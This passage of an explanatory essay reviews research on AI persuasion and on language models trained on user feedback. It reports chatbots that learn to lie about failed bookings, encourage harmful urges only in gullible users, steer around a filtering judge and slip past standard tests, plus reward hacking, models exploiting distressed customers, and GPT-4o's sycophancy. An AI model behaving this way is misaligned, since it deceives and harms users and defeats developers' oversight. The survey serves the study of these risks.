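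This weakens one argument for requiring AI systems to say only true things. Fréchette and colleagues suggest that the extra information receivers got under the ban is a reason to make misreporting harder. But most of that benefit came from mistakes by human senders. If senders had responded optimally to the actual receivers, the gap between the two versions would have been about a third as large.

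A company could use such data to design its messages. In *Encoding Human Behavior in Information Design through Deep Learning*, Yu, Tang and colleagues propose a neural network that chooses signaling schemes for receivers who aren't perfect Bayesians.

### Practice on simulated people

Paying people to play thousands of rounds is slow and expensive, so a sender might practice on language models instead. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to make these models err as people do. Their games use trial records from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, with a prosecutor as sender and the court as receiver. A language model split each trial into pieces of evidence and rated their strength, and 35 online workers checked a sample.

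Instead of describing a character for the model to play, the researchers gave it an equation to follow. One of their equations, Grether's α-β model, modifies Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the defendant is guilty than if he is innocent. When both exponents are 1, the formula is Bayes' rule. The receiver underweights the prior if α is below 1 and underweights the evidence if β is below 1.

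Large models could follow such equations from instructions alone, but small ones could not, so the researchers trained three small models with a reward for accuracy. On more extreme settings than those in training, the average distance between the model's stated belief and the equation's answer fell from about 26 percentage points to 19. The average improvement across the three models was 26.5%. This distance measures how closely a model follows the equation, so a smaller one doesn't show that the model predicts people better. Training also transferred poorly between some biases. Models trained only on Grether's equation became worse at imitating receivers who discount evidence against what they already believe.

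Cheng and colleagues used court verdicts to compare the models with real people. They estimated α, β and a cutoff for each of 446 court sessions, then tested seven models on ten of them. Claude Sonnet 4 matched 80% of the verdicts when given the equation and 71% when given a description of the judge's character. Five of the seven models did better with the equation, by 5 to 9 percentage points, and the other two, both Llama models, did slightly worse. The equations had an advantage because their numbers came from verdicts in the same sessions, while the descriptions conveyed only whether α and β were above or below 1.

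The researchers trained versions of three small models as prosecutors, some against Bayesian receivers only and others against a mixture of receiver types. They then tested all the versions on simulated receivers, with values of α and β estimated from the sessions with human players. Compared with Bayesian-only training, the mixture raised the average increase in belief from 26 to 44 percentage points for one model and from 20 to 34 for another, but lowered it from 42 to 39 for the third.

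These gains may not carry over to people. After training on the mixture, the prosecutors raised even the supposedly Bayesian receivers' average belief in guilt from 50% to between 98% and 99%. These receivers were credulous, like the simulated juror in Wei and colleagues' trial games, so a sender that practices on them may learn to exploit a weakness that real users don't share.

The choice of stand-in for human players also affects safety tests. When Cheng and colleagues had models try to manipulate other models, Claude Sonnet 4 posed little risk to receivers told to reason as Bayesians but often manipulated other kinds. A developer who tested only on rational stand-ins could miss the danger to people who reason differently.

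The Old Bailey estimates describe sessions of about 127 cases each, so they don't show that a language model can imitate an individual user, as the simulator in Harris and colleagues' model does. A more direct test would be to give a language model some of a laboratory receiver's guesses and see whether it can predict the rest.

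## Language models trained on simulated user feedback

A chatbot that developers keep retraining on users' ratings resembles the theory's learning sender. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest experiment to this, in which language models played the users. The main chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, is small and long superseded, so the results are better evidence about this kind of training than about current products.

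### The training loop

The chatbot had already been through safety training. Each round then had four steps:

1. The current version of the chatbot talks with many simulated users. The opening situations come from a pool of 128,000 that another model wrote.
2. A language model takes the user's point of view and rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The sixteenth of conversations with the highest ratings count as thumbs up, and the sixteenth with the lowest count as thumbs down. The rest play no part in the update.
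4. Training makes replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second group less likely.

The researchers repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. The method in step 4, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only good and bad examples, whereas many other methods need two replies to the same message. This makes it well suited to the feedback companies get for free.

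In the theory's terms this is partial feedback, but the exploration is much cruder. Castiglioni and colleagues' sender sets rounds aside for tests, whereas the chatbot draws its replies at random, as language models normally do, and training keeps whatever scores well. This process found the best-scoring replies within a few rounds, although safety training had often made them unlikely enough that it might never have found them.

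### What the chatbot learned

In the first set of runs, every simulated user was willing to reward harmful replies.

| Setting | Opening situations | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 76,800 | Support for a harmful urge, such as gambling, theft or drug use | Encourage the urge, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | 12,800 | No mention that the booking had failed | Claim that it had succeeded, cast doubt on the trip, or keep asking for details |
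| Advice on actions | 25,600 | A good experience after the user took a risk, such as trying smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users took the risk |
| Politics | 12,800 | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The untrained chatbot almost always behaved well in the therapy and booking settings. In politics it was already sycophantic, and training made it more so. Some habits also spread between settings. A chatbot trained only to give advice on risky actions later lied about bookings. Harmful behavior emerged in the same way in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

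The booking setting most resembles the theory, because the chatbot has access to the booking's outcome and the user doesn't. But every booking in the experiment failed, so "you're booked" carried no information, and the lie earned good ratings only because the simulated users didn't know that every booking failed. In the therapy and politics settings, the chatbot had no hidden fact to report, and it won approval by telling users what they wanted to hear.

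### Finding the 2%

Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into two types, because many people would disapprove of a therapist who encouraged them to gamble. "Gameable" users rated harmful encouragement highly, and the others preferred sound advice. The chatbot received a short profile of each user, as if from memory of earlier conversations. Gameable users' profiles suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other profiles suggested independence.

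Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

The model had to tell the two types of user apart to gain from harmful replies. Suppose it had to treat everyone alike, and that a harmful reply raised a gameable user's rating by g points and lowered anyone else's by l points. With 2% of users gameable, the average rating would rise only if g were more than 49 times l. A rating on a ten-point scale can rise by at most 9 points, so harmful replies would have had to lower other users' ratings by less than 0.2 points (the author's calculation). With the profiles, the model could give harmful replies only to gameable users, which would raise its average rating however few of them there were.

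Unlike Castiglioni and colleagues' sender, this chatbot had no list of possible types and wasn't told that types existed. It learned them from the correlation between profiles and ratings, and any correlation would have been enough. In one variant, half of the users were gameable, and the profiles differed only in favorite color, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned to target the red group faster than it had learned to target the gullible one.

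Two other variants, also with half of the users gameable, gave the chatbot less information about the user's type. In one, the chatbot saw no profile, and the two types sent similar opening messages. It had difficulty telling them apart when it could send only one reply, but not when it could send two. In the other, the opening messages were identical, so only the user's later messages could reveal her type. The chatbot behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

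With that error rate, about four in five of the harmful conversations involved a gameable user. If only 2% of users had been gameable, the same error rate would have reduced that share to about one in 14, and the bad ratings from the other 13 would have discouraged the behavior (the author's calculation). Williams and colleagues also expect the rates to depend on the mix of users. The 2% result therefore relies on profiles that make the types easy to tell apart. A real assistant that remembers past conversations might have equally clear cues for some users and much weaker ones for others.

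The researchers also asked a chatbot trained with simulated users, 10% of them gameable, to write out its reasoning before replying. One user was a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was struggling to stay awake at work. The chatbot told him to take a small dose when his profile described him as dependent on it, but helped him look for other ways to manage stress when the profile described him as open to them. In the first case, its reasoning included the aim to "validate his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy". More often, the chatbot justified harmful advice as good for the user. This is weak evidence of intent, because the instructions strongly pushed the model to state its motives and written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at a reply.

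### Safety training, filters and tests

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix standard safety examples into the training data in every round. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when these examples made up 75% of the data.

The second was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each update. The researchers tried giving it a plain instruction, a list of principles, or a five-point harm scale. They also tried using the rejected conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best.

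The judge failed in two ways. In therapy talk and politics, it caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that got through. In the booking setting, the judge could see the failed bookings, and its instructions listed hiding such errors as an example of deception. The chatbot stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead steered users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather, and the judge often missed that.

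Standard tests mostly failed to detect the behavior. The researchers ran two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language on the trained chatbots. Scores often barely changed, even when every user in training was gameable, and when only 2% were, the scores matched the original model's. Adding safety examples to the training improved the chatbot's test scores but didn't make it much safer in therapy conversations. A general test is unlikely to include the cues that trigger the behavior, so a developer would have to inspect the chatbot's replies to the kinds of users it was trained on.

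### Senders trained for persuasion games

Williams and colleagues rewarded approval. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, rewarded persuasion itself, in a game modeled on Kamenica and Gentzkow's. A language model argues for a claim taken from a debate site or an earlier persuasion study. Another language model, the receiver, then states its position on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The reward is

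score of the receiver's final position − score of the position it would take on its prior alone

They trained a small sender, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on about 2,700 such cases against a single receiver, then tested it on 475 cases against that receiver and two others. The table shows the average gain in points on the scale, before and after training with one of their two algorithms.

| Receiver | One message, before | One message, after | Three messages, before | Three messages, after |
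|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (used in training) | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.21 | 1.45 | 1.34 | 1.67 |

Training improved the sender's results against all three receivers, so what it learned wasn't specific to one of them. But the choice of receiver affected the results far more than training did. Against the Llama receiver, the trained sender's 0.38 was close to the 0.44 of an untrained model with 70 billion parameters, and well below the 1.27 of DeepSeek-R1, the strongest sender tested.

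Cheng and You don't calculate the best possible gain, so they check only whether play follows the theory's general pattern. Gains tended to be larger when the receiver began with medium or high confidence in the claim, roughly as the theory predicts. Larger models also varied their messages more over the three rounds, which Cheng and You take as a sign of strategic disclosure, though a reworded message may not contain new information.

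If the receiver's position is its belief in the claim, rounded to the nearest of the seven points, Bayes plausibility sets a rough ceiling on the average gain of less than one point, all of it from rounding (the author's calculation). Every average against the Mistral receiver is above that ceiling. Under that assumption, the sender did better than the theoretical optimum, which is possible only because the receiver wasn't Bayesian. The sender also saw the state before writing and had announced no rule, so a rational receiver would have treated its messages as cheap talk.

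Cheng and You had 45 people review 149 conversations and concluded that the receiver's changes of position were reasonable in direction and size. That makes the receiver more plausible, but the reviewers were judging someone else's reactions.

### Ordinary audiences and newer models

Later experiments left out the simulated users designed to reward harm. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models with about 8 billion parameters each to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people with varied biographies chose between two versions of each text, and training made the models more likely to produce the version the majority chose. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

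Harmful content rose in nine of ten comparisons, but mostly from a low level. For Qwen3-8B, the share of sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.9% to as much as 1.4%, and the share of posts with disinformation rose from 1.7% to as much as 4.8%. For the Llama model, disinformation in posts fell from 7.8% to 5.5% under the same training method. An ordinary audience thus seems to reward some falsehood, but not to cause the wholesale change that Williams and colleagues produced. El and Zou checked the simulated audience against real people in one case, and it was a good guide to their preferences. The trained Llama model's sales pitches won 56% of comparisons judged by simulated customers and 56% of those judged by real people.

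Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) made the reward more precise in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*. Their simulated listener resists for one of four hidden reasons: a firm belief, a threat to its identity, a dislike of pressure, or mixed feelings. After each of the sender's turns, the researchers measured how likely the listener model was to answer yes to three questions, such as whether it felt more open to the proposal than before. The sender earns one reward for raising these probabilities and another for the final decision.

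A sender with only 4 billion parameters then won full acceptance in 52.5% of 120 test scenarios. The rate was 35.8% for the same model trained without the belief reward and 25.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of the models not trained for the task. Training with the belief reward alone gave a rate of only 19.2%, because the sender made listeners receptive without getting them to commit. The first sender also won 75% and 45% of a smaller set of scenarios against two listener models that were not used in its training.

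This sender explores in a way that the 2024 chatbot's training did not. About 80% of its opening messages ask what worries the listener, and it offers plans and asks for a decision only later. It can learn about the listener's type within a single conversation, before trying an argument that might not suit them. Claude Haiku 4.5 did much the same without this training. A company couldn't copy the reward directly, because it has no access to a customer's internal probabilities from which to read her beliefs. Liu and colleagues also did not test the sender on people.

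Training a model on whole conversations doesn't remove the incentive to game the reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a model trained this way with simulated users. It still exploited its reward model, for example by stacking several questions in one reply, much as it had when trained on single replies.

Many current models can already target vulnerable people without being trained on simulated user feedback. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, asked 15 models to advise customers on 540 everyday choices, then gave each model a hidden instruction to promote the option it had not recommended. Twelve of them used a customer's distress or money worries as a reason to take that option. Among the nine open models, mentioning money trouble raised the rate of such exploitation by 10.4 percentage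 points compared with a matched customer without money worries, and distress raised it by 6.7 points. Customers who admitted to knowing little about the subject were slightly safer than those who claimed to know a lot.

One of the newest models tested, GPT-6.1-sol, promoted the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of replies. That is encouraging, but a model that resists an instruction to do this could still learn to do it from thousands of updates that reward the behavior. Filters may have improved too. Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers that recognized exploitative replies with 79% accuracy, whereas general-purpose models acting as judges averaged at most 62%. The classifiers did worse on kinds of vulnerability that were missing from their training data.

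### Are the simulated users too easy to exploit?

Williams and colleagues told the language models simulating users to reward bad replies, so it may be unsurprising that training produced them. They accept that parts of the setup are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails and risky choices that turn out well. They say they wanted to show that such behavior can emerge, not how often it does, and argue that this only requires that a small minority of real users would give such feedback.

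When a model books a flight, users can't see whether the booking failed, so even sensible people would give a high rating to a false claim that it succeeded, until they got to the airport and found they had no booking.

The therapy result has more requirements: some people must reward harmful encouragement, the system must be able to recognize them, and their ratings must be frequent and consistent enough to affect training. Such people plausibly exist, but recognizing them is harder, for the reasons given above, and simulated users probably make it look easier than it is. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) finds that simulated customers volunteer more specific information than real ones and are more uniformly polite, which creates an "easy mode" for the systems they test. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 15% of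 people's. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing tasks and also finds a large gap.

The simulated ratings were also more complete and consistent than real ones. Every conversation received a rating, and gameable users were told to rate from a fixed point of view. Real users give ratings only occasionally, and sometimes for reasons unrelated to the reply. However, *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that even a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can teach a model false information, which it then repeats to everyone. Those users were coordinating an attack, which vulnerable people don't do, but they had no access beyond the feedback buttons.

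The minority argument is a valid warning about the training method, but it can't be used to estimate how often the problem occurs in real products. That rate depends on what live users reward. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) cites one system in which training on real positive reactions led to both a measured gain and pressure to game the reward.

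## Randomized trials of AI persuasion on people

Simulated listeners may be easier to persuade than people, so a better test of a learning sender is to train it on some people's reactions and then try it on others. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) did this in three experiments. The 76,977 participants reported in the paper were 42,357 different people, because some took part more than once. All were UK adults who took paid surveys on the site Prolific between December 2024 and May 2025.

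Each participant in the treatment group rated a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100, talked with a language model instructed to argue for the statement, and then rated it again. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of 707 statements, one of 19 models and one of eight persuasion strategies for the model to use. They also randomized whether the model had information about the participant. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and most of its members chatted about a harmless topic, such as cats or dogs. The persuasive effect, measured as the difference between the two groups' average opinions afterward, averaged about nine points.

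### Training on people's reactions

The researchers used conversations from the first experiment to make models more persuasive in the other two:

1. They took 56,283 conversations and cut each into partial ones, ending after the first turn, the second turn and so on.
2. They trained a version of GPT-4o as a reward model. Given a partial conversation, it predicted how persuasive the whole conversation would turn out to be.
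3. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the participant saw only the one that the reward model scored highest.

The table gives the persuasive effect in percentage points, with and without the reward model. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

| Model | Possible replies per turn | Without reward model | With reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
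| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 5.9 | 9.0 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 12 | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 12 | 8.4 | 8.1 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 12 | 8.6 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 12 | 11.4 | 11.5 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 20 | 8.6 | 8.9 |
| Grok-3 | 20 | 9.1 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | 20 | 10.5 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 20 | 11.8 | 12.7 |

On average, the reward model added 2.32 points for the two Llama models, whose weights are public, and 0.63 points for the commercial ones. It made the small Llama model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models write more uniform replies, which gives the reward model less variety to choose from. The commercial models gained only in the experiment with 20 replies to choose from, but the experiment with 12 had too few participants to rule out a gain of the same size.

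In the theory's terms, the first experiment was exploration and the later ones were exploitation, as in the algorithm for a sender without a clue. In the part of the first experiment where GPT-4o discussed a wide range of issues, support for the statement averaged 71.8 after conversations that used the best strategy, which was to supply plenty of facts and evidence, and 69.7 across all eight strategies. Exploring by picking a strategy at random therefore lowered support by an average of about two points per conversation, compared with always using the best one (the author's calculation).

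The reward model could not make full use of the first experiment's findings because it chose among replies written under the same strategy, so it could not switch a conversation from storytelling to facts. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore think its measured gain is probably a lower bound. It was also trained only once, offline, whereas an online learner would keep correcting its predictions based on how people reacted to the replies it selected. However, it had better feedback than most products get, because participants reported their opinions before and after the conversation. Live systems usually have only clicks, ratings and return visits.

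Copying successful conversations worked less well than predicting success. The researchers also trained the Llama models to imitate 9,270 conversations in which opinions had moved further than expected. This added only 0.26 points, which could be due to chance. A conversation may go well because of the person rather than the words, so much of what the models learned to imitate probably wasn't what changed people's opinions.

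### What personal data added

Giving the model information about the participant raised the persuasive effect by an average of 0.43 points, from a base of 8.5. The simplest method put the participant's initial rating and their written reasons for it into the model's instructions. The other methods also used nine other facts, such as age, education, party and trust in AI, either in imitation training or in the reward model. No method added more than one point in any experiment.

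The reward model added 2.32 points for the Llama models, far more than the average gain from personal data. For the commercial models, it added only 0.63 points, slightly more than that average gain.

The small gain is consistent with the theory, in which knowing the receiver helps only if people respond differently to the same messages and the sender's information predicts those differences. Hackenburg and colleagues take the result as evidence that the differences are small. If the same argument works best on everyone, even perfect knowledge of a person doesn't help the sender choose it. But the differences may be larger, and the sender's information too weak to predict them. In the earlier example with two cutoffs, the sender did best to ignore a simulator that put users in the correct half less than two thirds of the time. Age and party may well predict someone's reaction to a particular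 argument less reliably than that. The trial can't separate the two explanations, because nobody observed how each participant would have responded to the messages she didn't get.

The trial's outcome measure also left out one way a sender profits in the theory. There, a sender who knows that a user is easy to convince profits by giving her weaker evidence and recommending more things to her. The trial scored the sender on how far opinions moved, so it had no reason to weaken its case for anybody.

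The sender without personal data could also learn about participants as they talked, which would have narrowed the gap. But participants may not have revealed much. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), another trial of chatbots on political issues, the median conversation contained 68 words from the participant and 614 from the chatbot.

Personal data might be more useful for deciding whom to approach than what to say. The most persuasive combinations of model, strategy and training had an effect of 15.9 points on average, but 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed with the statement. Part of that difference arises because people who disagree have more room to move. Still, a campaign that knew who disagreed could gain far more by talking to them than the 0.43 points it might gain by tailoring its arguments. That estimate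 doesn't include the benefit of choosing whom to approach, because the experiments assigned participants at random.

Other research on tailoring is divided. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic data about its opponent, as well as large studies in which tailoring had little advantage over a strong generic prompt. Akbulut and colleagues also describe the findings as conflicting. Half a point is a reasonable estimate of how much a short questionnaire helps a persuader in a single conversation. An assistant that remembers months of conversations has much more information about the user, so its advantage could be larger.

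### More claims, less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. Its ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of the claims. 81% of the claims were accurate, but several of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

| Change | Change in persuasive effect (points) | Change in share of accurate claims (points) |
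|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward model, Llama models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Reward model, commercial models with 20 replies | +0.8 | −0.3 (could be chance) |
| Imitation training, Llama models | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| Instructions to fabricate, Llama-3.1-405B | −0.7 (could be chance) | −2.5 |

The fact-heavy strategy had the same side effect. It led the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to make more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other strategies, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, the chatbots averaged 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across all conversations. A participant in one of the conversations predicted to be most persuasive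 therefore got about seven inaccurate claims and 16 accurate ones, compared with about one and five in an average conversation (the author's calculation).

The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making more claims. When the researchers told a model to fabricate, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Conditions with more inaccurate claims weren't more persuasive either, once the analysis controlled for the total number of claims. That total predicted persuasion better, with each additional claim associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. But the reward model must also have selected for something besides more claims. It added only 1.15 claims per conversation for the Llama models, which at 0.3 points each would account for about a seventh of its 2.32-point gain (again the author's calculation).

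In Bayesian persuasion, accuracy can fall as persuasion rises. This happens when the prosecutor labels more innocent defendants "guilty", but the judge's average belief in guilt stays at 30%. In the randomized trial, average opinion rose while accuracy fell. A receiver who knew the sender's rule would treat each claim as weaker evidence if a larger share of claims were inaccurate, so the extra inaccuracy could not raise her average belief.

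People can reasonably change their opinions about policies when they learn something new, since these opinions are not beliefs about a single fact. Hackenburg and colleagues favor this kind of explanation, since most of the chatbot's claims were accurate. But a rational listener would also allow for the chatbot's one-sided instructions and its error rate, and the participants had little chance to do so. They were told in the consent form that they might talk with an AI model, but were not told until the debriefing that the study was about political persuasion.

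People are also poor at spotting inaccurate claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and how much participants felt their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The participants resembled the theory's imperfect receivers, who trust the sender too much or, like the judge shown several copies of one report, count every item as separate evidence. The study can't establish why making more claims would persuade people. Each claim might add a little, having more of them might raise the chance that one suits the listener, or the number of claims might simply make the case look strong.

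If misplaced trust is part of the problem, telling people about the sender should help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested this by showing some participants a general warning before they talked with a persuasive model. In one study, another group also learned about the model's motives. The warning gave some protection, but it would have made no difference to the theory's receiver, who already knows the sender's interests.

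### Newer models against human experts

The 2026 trial by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people and used newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Its AI persuaders tried to change opinions with the fact-heavy strategy that had worked best in 2025. The table compares the AI persuaders with human ones, most of whom could win prizes of up to £1,000.

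| Persuader | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| AI | 13.9 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament among survey workers | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 |

These results confirm that current models are effective persuaders, but they don't show how much models improved after 2025, because the AI used the most effective known strategy for changing opinions, conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes rather than an average of nine, and the debaters had picked the issues they expected to argue most persuasively.

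Volume again appears to explain the AI's advantage. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

The coaching also tested whether debaters could learn from feedback. Over eight hours, 43 debaters studied transcripts of their own conversations, marked with how much each one had shifted the other person's view, and could see what the AI would have said at any point. They then made about 50% more claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could be chance. Each debater had about 20 past conversations to learn from, compared with the 56,283 used to build the reward model.

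### How much of the effect lasts

In the first of the 2025 experiments, the researchers contacted participants again after a month. GPT-4o's effect had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2 in one set of conversations and from 9.0 to 3.8 in another, so 36% to 42% of it remained. Some participants had instead read a 200-word message from the same model, which moved opinions by 6.1 points initially and 3.0 after a month. Conversation was clearly more persuasive at first, but a month later it had almost no measurable advantage over the message.

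The 2026 trial followed people for longer. Five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. A single conversation therefore has little lasting effect. Repeated contact might sustain or increase the effect, or people might become harder to persuade. Follow-ups after one conversation cannot distinguish these possibilities, which matter for an assistant that people consult every day.

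### From opinions to actions

In the theory, the sender wants the receiver to act, but most trials measure only opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 people in the UK to sign real petitions, which required a name and an email address. Talking with a persuasive model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. In the 2026 trial against human experts, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers who had worked for a firm that raised money for the charity. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

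The petition experiments found no sign that the messages that changed opinions most also got more people to act. The correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight strategies. These estimates are imprecise because there were so few conditions. But the fact-heavy strategy, one of the best at changing opinions, was the worst of the eight at getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the model combine all the others.

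The cutoff model offers one explanation. Someone just below her cutoff needs only a small push to act, while someone far below it does not act even after a large change of opinion. The data fit this pattern, since opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the cause beforehand, while signing rose mainly among people who already supported it.

A sender that learns from opinions may therefore choose strategies that are less effective at changing what people do. A reward model trained like the one in the 2025 experiments would tend to favor facts, although other strategies won more signatures. A company that trained on signatures or purchases would avoid this mistake. It could also gain from exploring, since the combined strategy beat the average of all eight strategies by about four points (the author's calculation).

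Signing a petition or donating up to £1 requires little commitment. Choosing a president matters more to most people, and opinions about candidates seem harder to change. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a trial with more than 2,000 participants in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favored Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her.

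Paying participants may matter more than any of these differences in outcome. The theory's receiver always reads the message, and survey participants have a financial reason to do the same. In the 2025 experiments they could stop after two turns and keep their fee, but they continued for seven turns on average, so they evidently found the conversations somewhat interesting. Outside a survey, few people may choose to spend ten minutes arguing with a chatbot about tax policy. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that digital content varies much more in how many people it reaches than in how strongly it persuades each person. A sender that learns from live users would therefore have a strong incentive to learn how to keep them talking, a skill that none of these experiments was designed to train.

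## Observations of deployed systems that learn from users

One of the best-documented cases of a company training a language model on what live users do comes from advertising. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learned from past clicks how to write ads, and reports the results when Meta, which owns Facebook, gave it to advertisers.

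### An ad writer trained on clicks

Meta's Text Generation tool takes an advertiser's text and suggests variations on it. The advertiser can run up to five versions of an ad, and Meta's delivery system favors the ones that perform best. The tool's first models only imitated examples of well-written ads. Their successor, AdLlama, a small model with 7 billion parameters, went through a further stage of training:

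1. Advertisers had long been testing several human-written texts for the same ad. The researchers collected pairs of these ads that differed only in the text, with the same image, title and target audience.
2. In each pair, they counted the text with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) as the better one, and trained a reward model on these comparisons.
3. The language model wrote new ads, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring texts more likely. Penalties kept the model from writing at length or drifting far from its earlier style.

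From February 16 to April 25, 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to either AdLlama or the latest imitation model. The click-through rate was about 3.3% with AdLlama and 3.1% with the imitation model, a relative increase of 6.7% (p = 0.0296), or about two more clicks per thousand views. The 95% confidence interval for the relative increase runs from about 0.7% to 13% (the author's calculation), so the test is better evidence that training on clicks helped than of the size of the effect.

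Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, which gave the delivery system more texts to choose from. Since Meta randomized advertisers rather than individual texts, some of the 6.7% increase in click-through rate may come from this wider choice, not better writing.

Meta's loop has the theory's repeated rounds and observed actions. Its feedback is partial because a click doesn't show why someone clicked. Advertisers had already done the exploring by trying out texts on Facebook users for years, with some users seeing the weaker versions, and the reward model learned from the results.

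Online persuasion theory fits AdLlama less well in other respects. AdLlama learned in a single offline round and got no feedback on its own ads, so, as Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues point out, it could not explore formats missing from the old data. An advertiser also has to pick a text before anyone sees it, and may reject one that would have won clicks. Nobody tells the people who see the ads the rule for choosing messages. The model also doesn't observe the state, which here is the quality of the product. It works from the advertiser's text and has no independent information about quality, so it can't make its message depend on whether the product is good.

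The researchers measured clicks, views and the number of ads and variations, all of which matter to Meta and its advertisers. They chose clicks as a stand-in for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. They did not measure whether the extra clicks led people to something they were glad to have found.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on a mix of reward signals for things like whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a GPT-4o update that went wrong after the company changed this mix.

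The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought user ratings had probably made this worse, because they sometimes favor agreeable replies. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

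Before the release, a few expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. The automated test results generally looked good, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test (a comparison of two versions on live users) also seemed to like it. OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the testers' concerns and completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, after watching early usage and feedback, it had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

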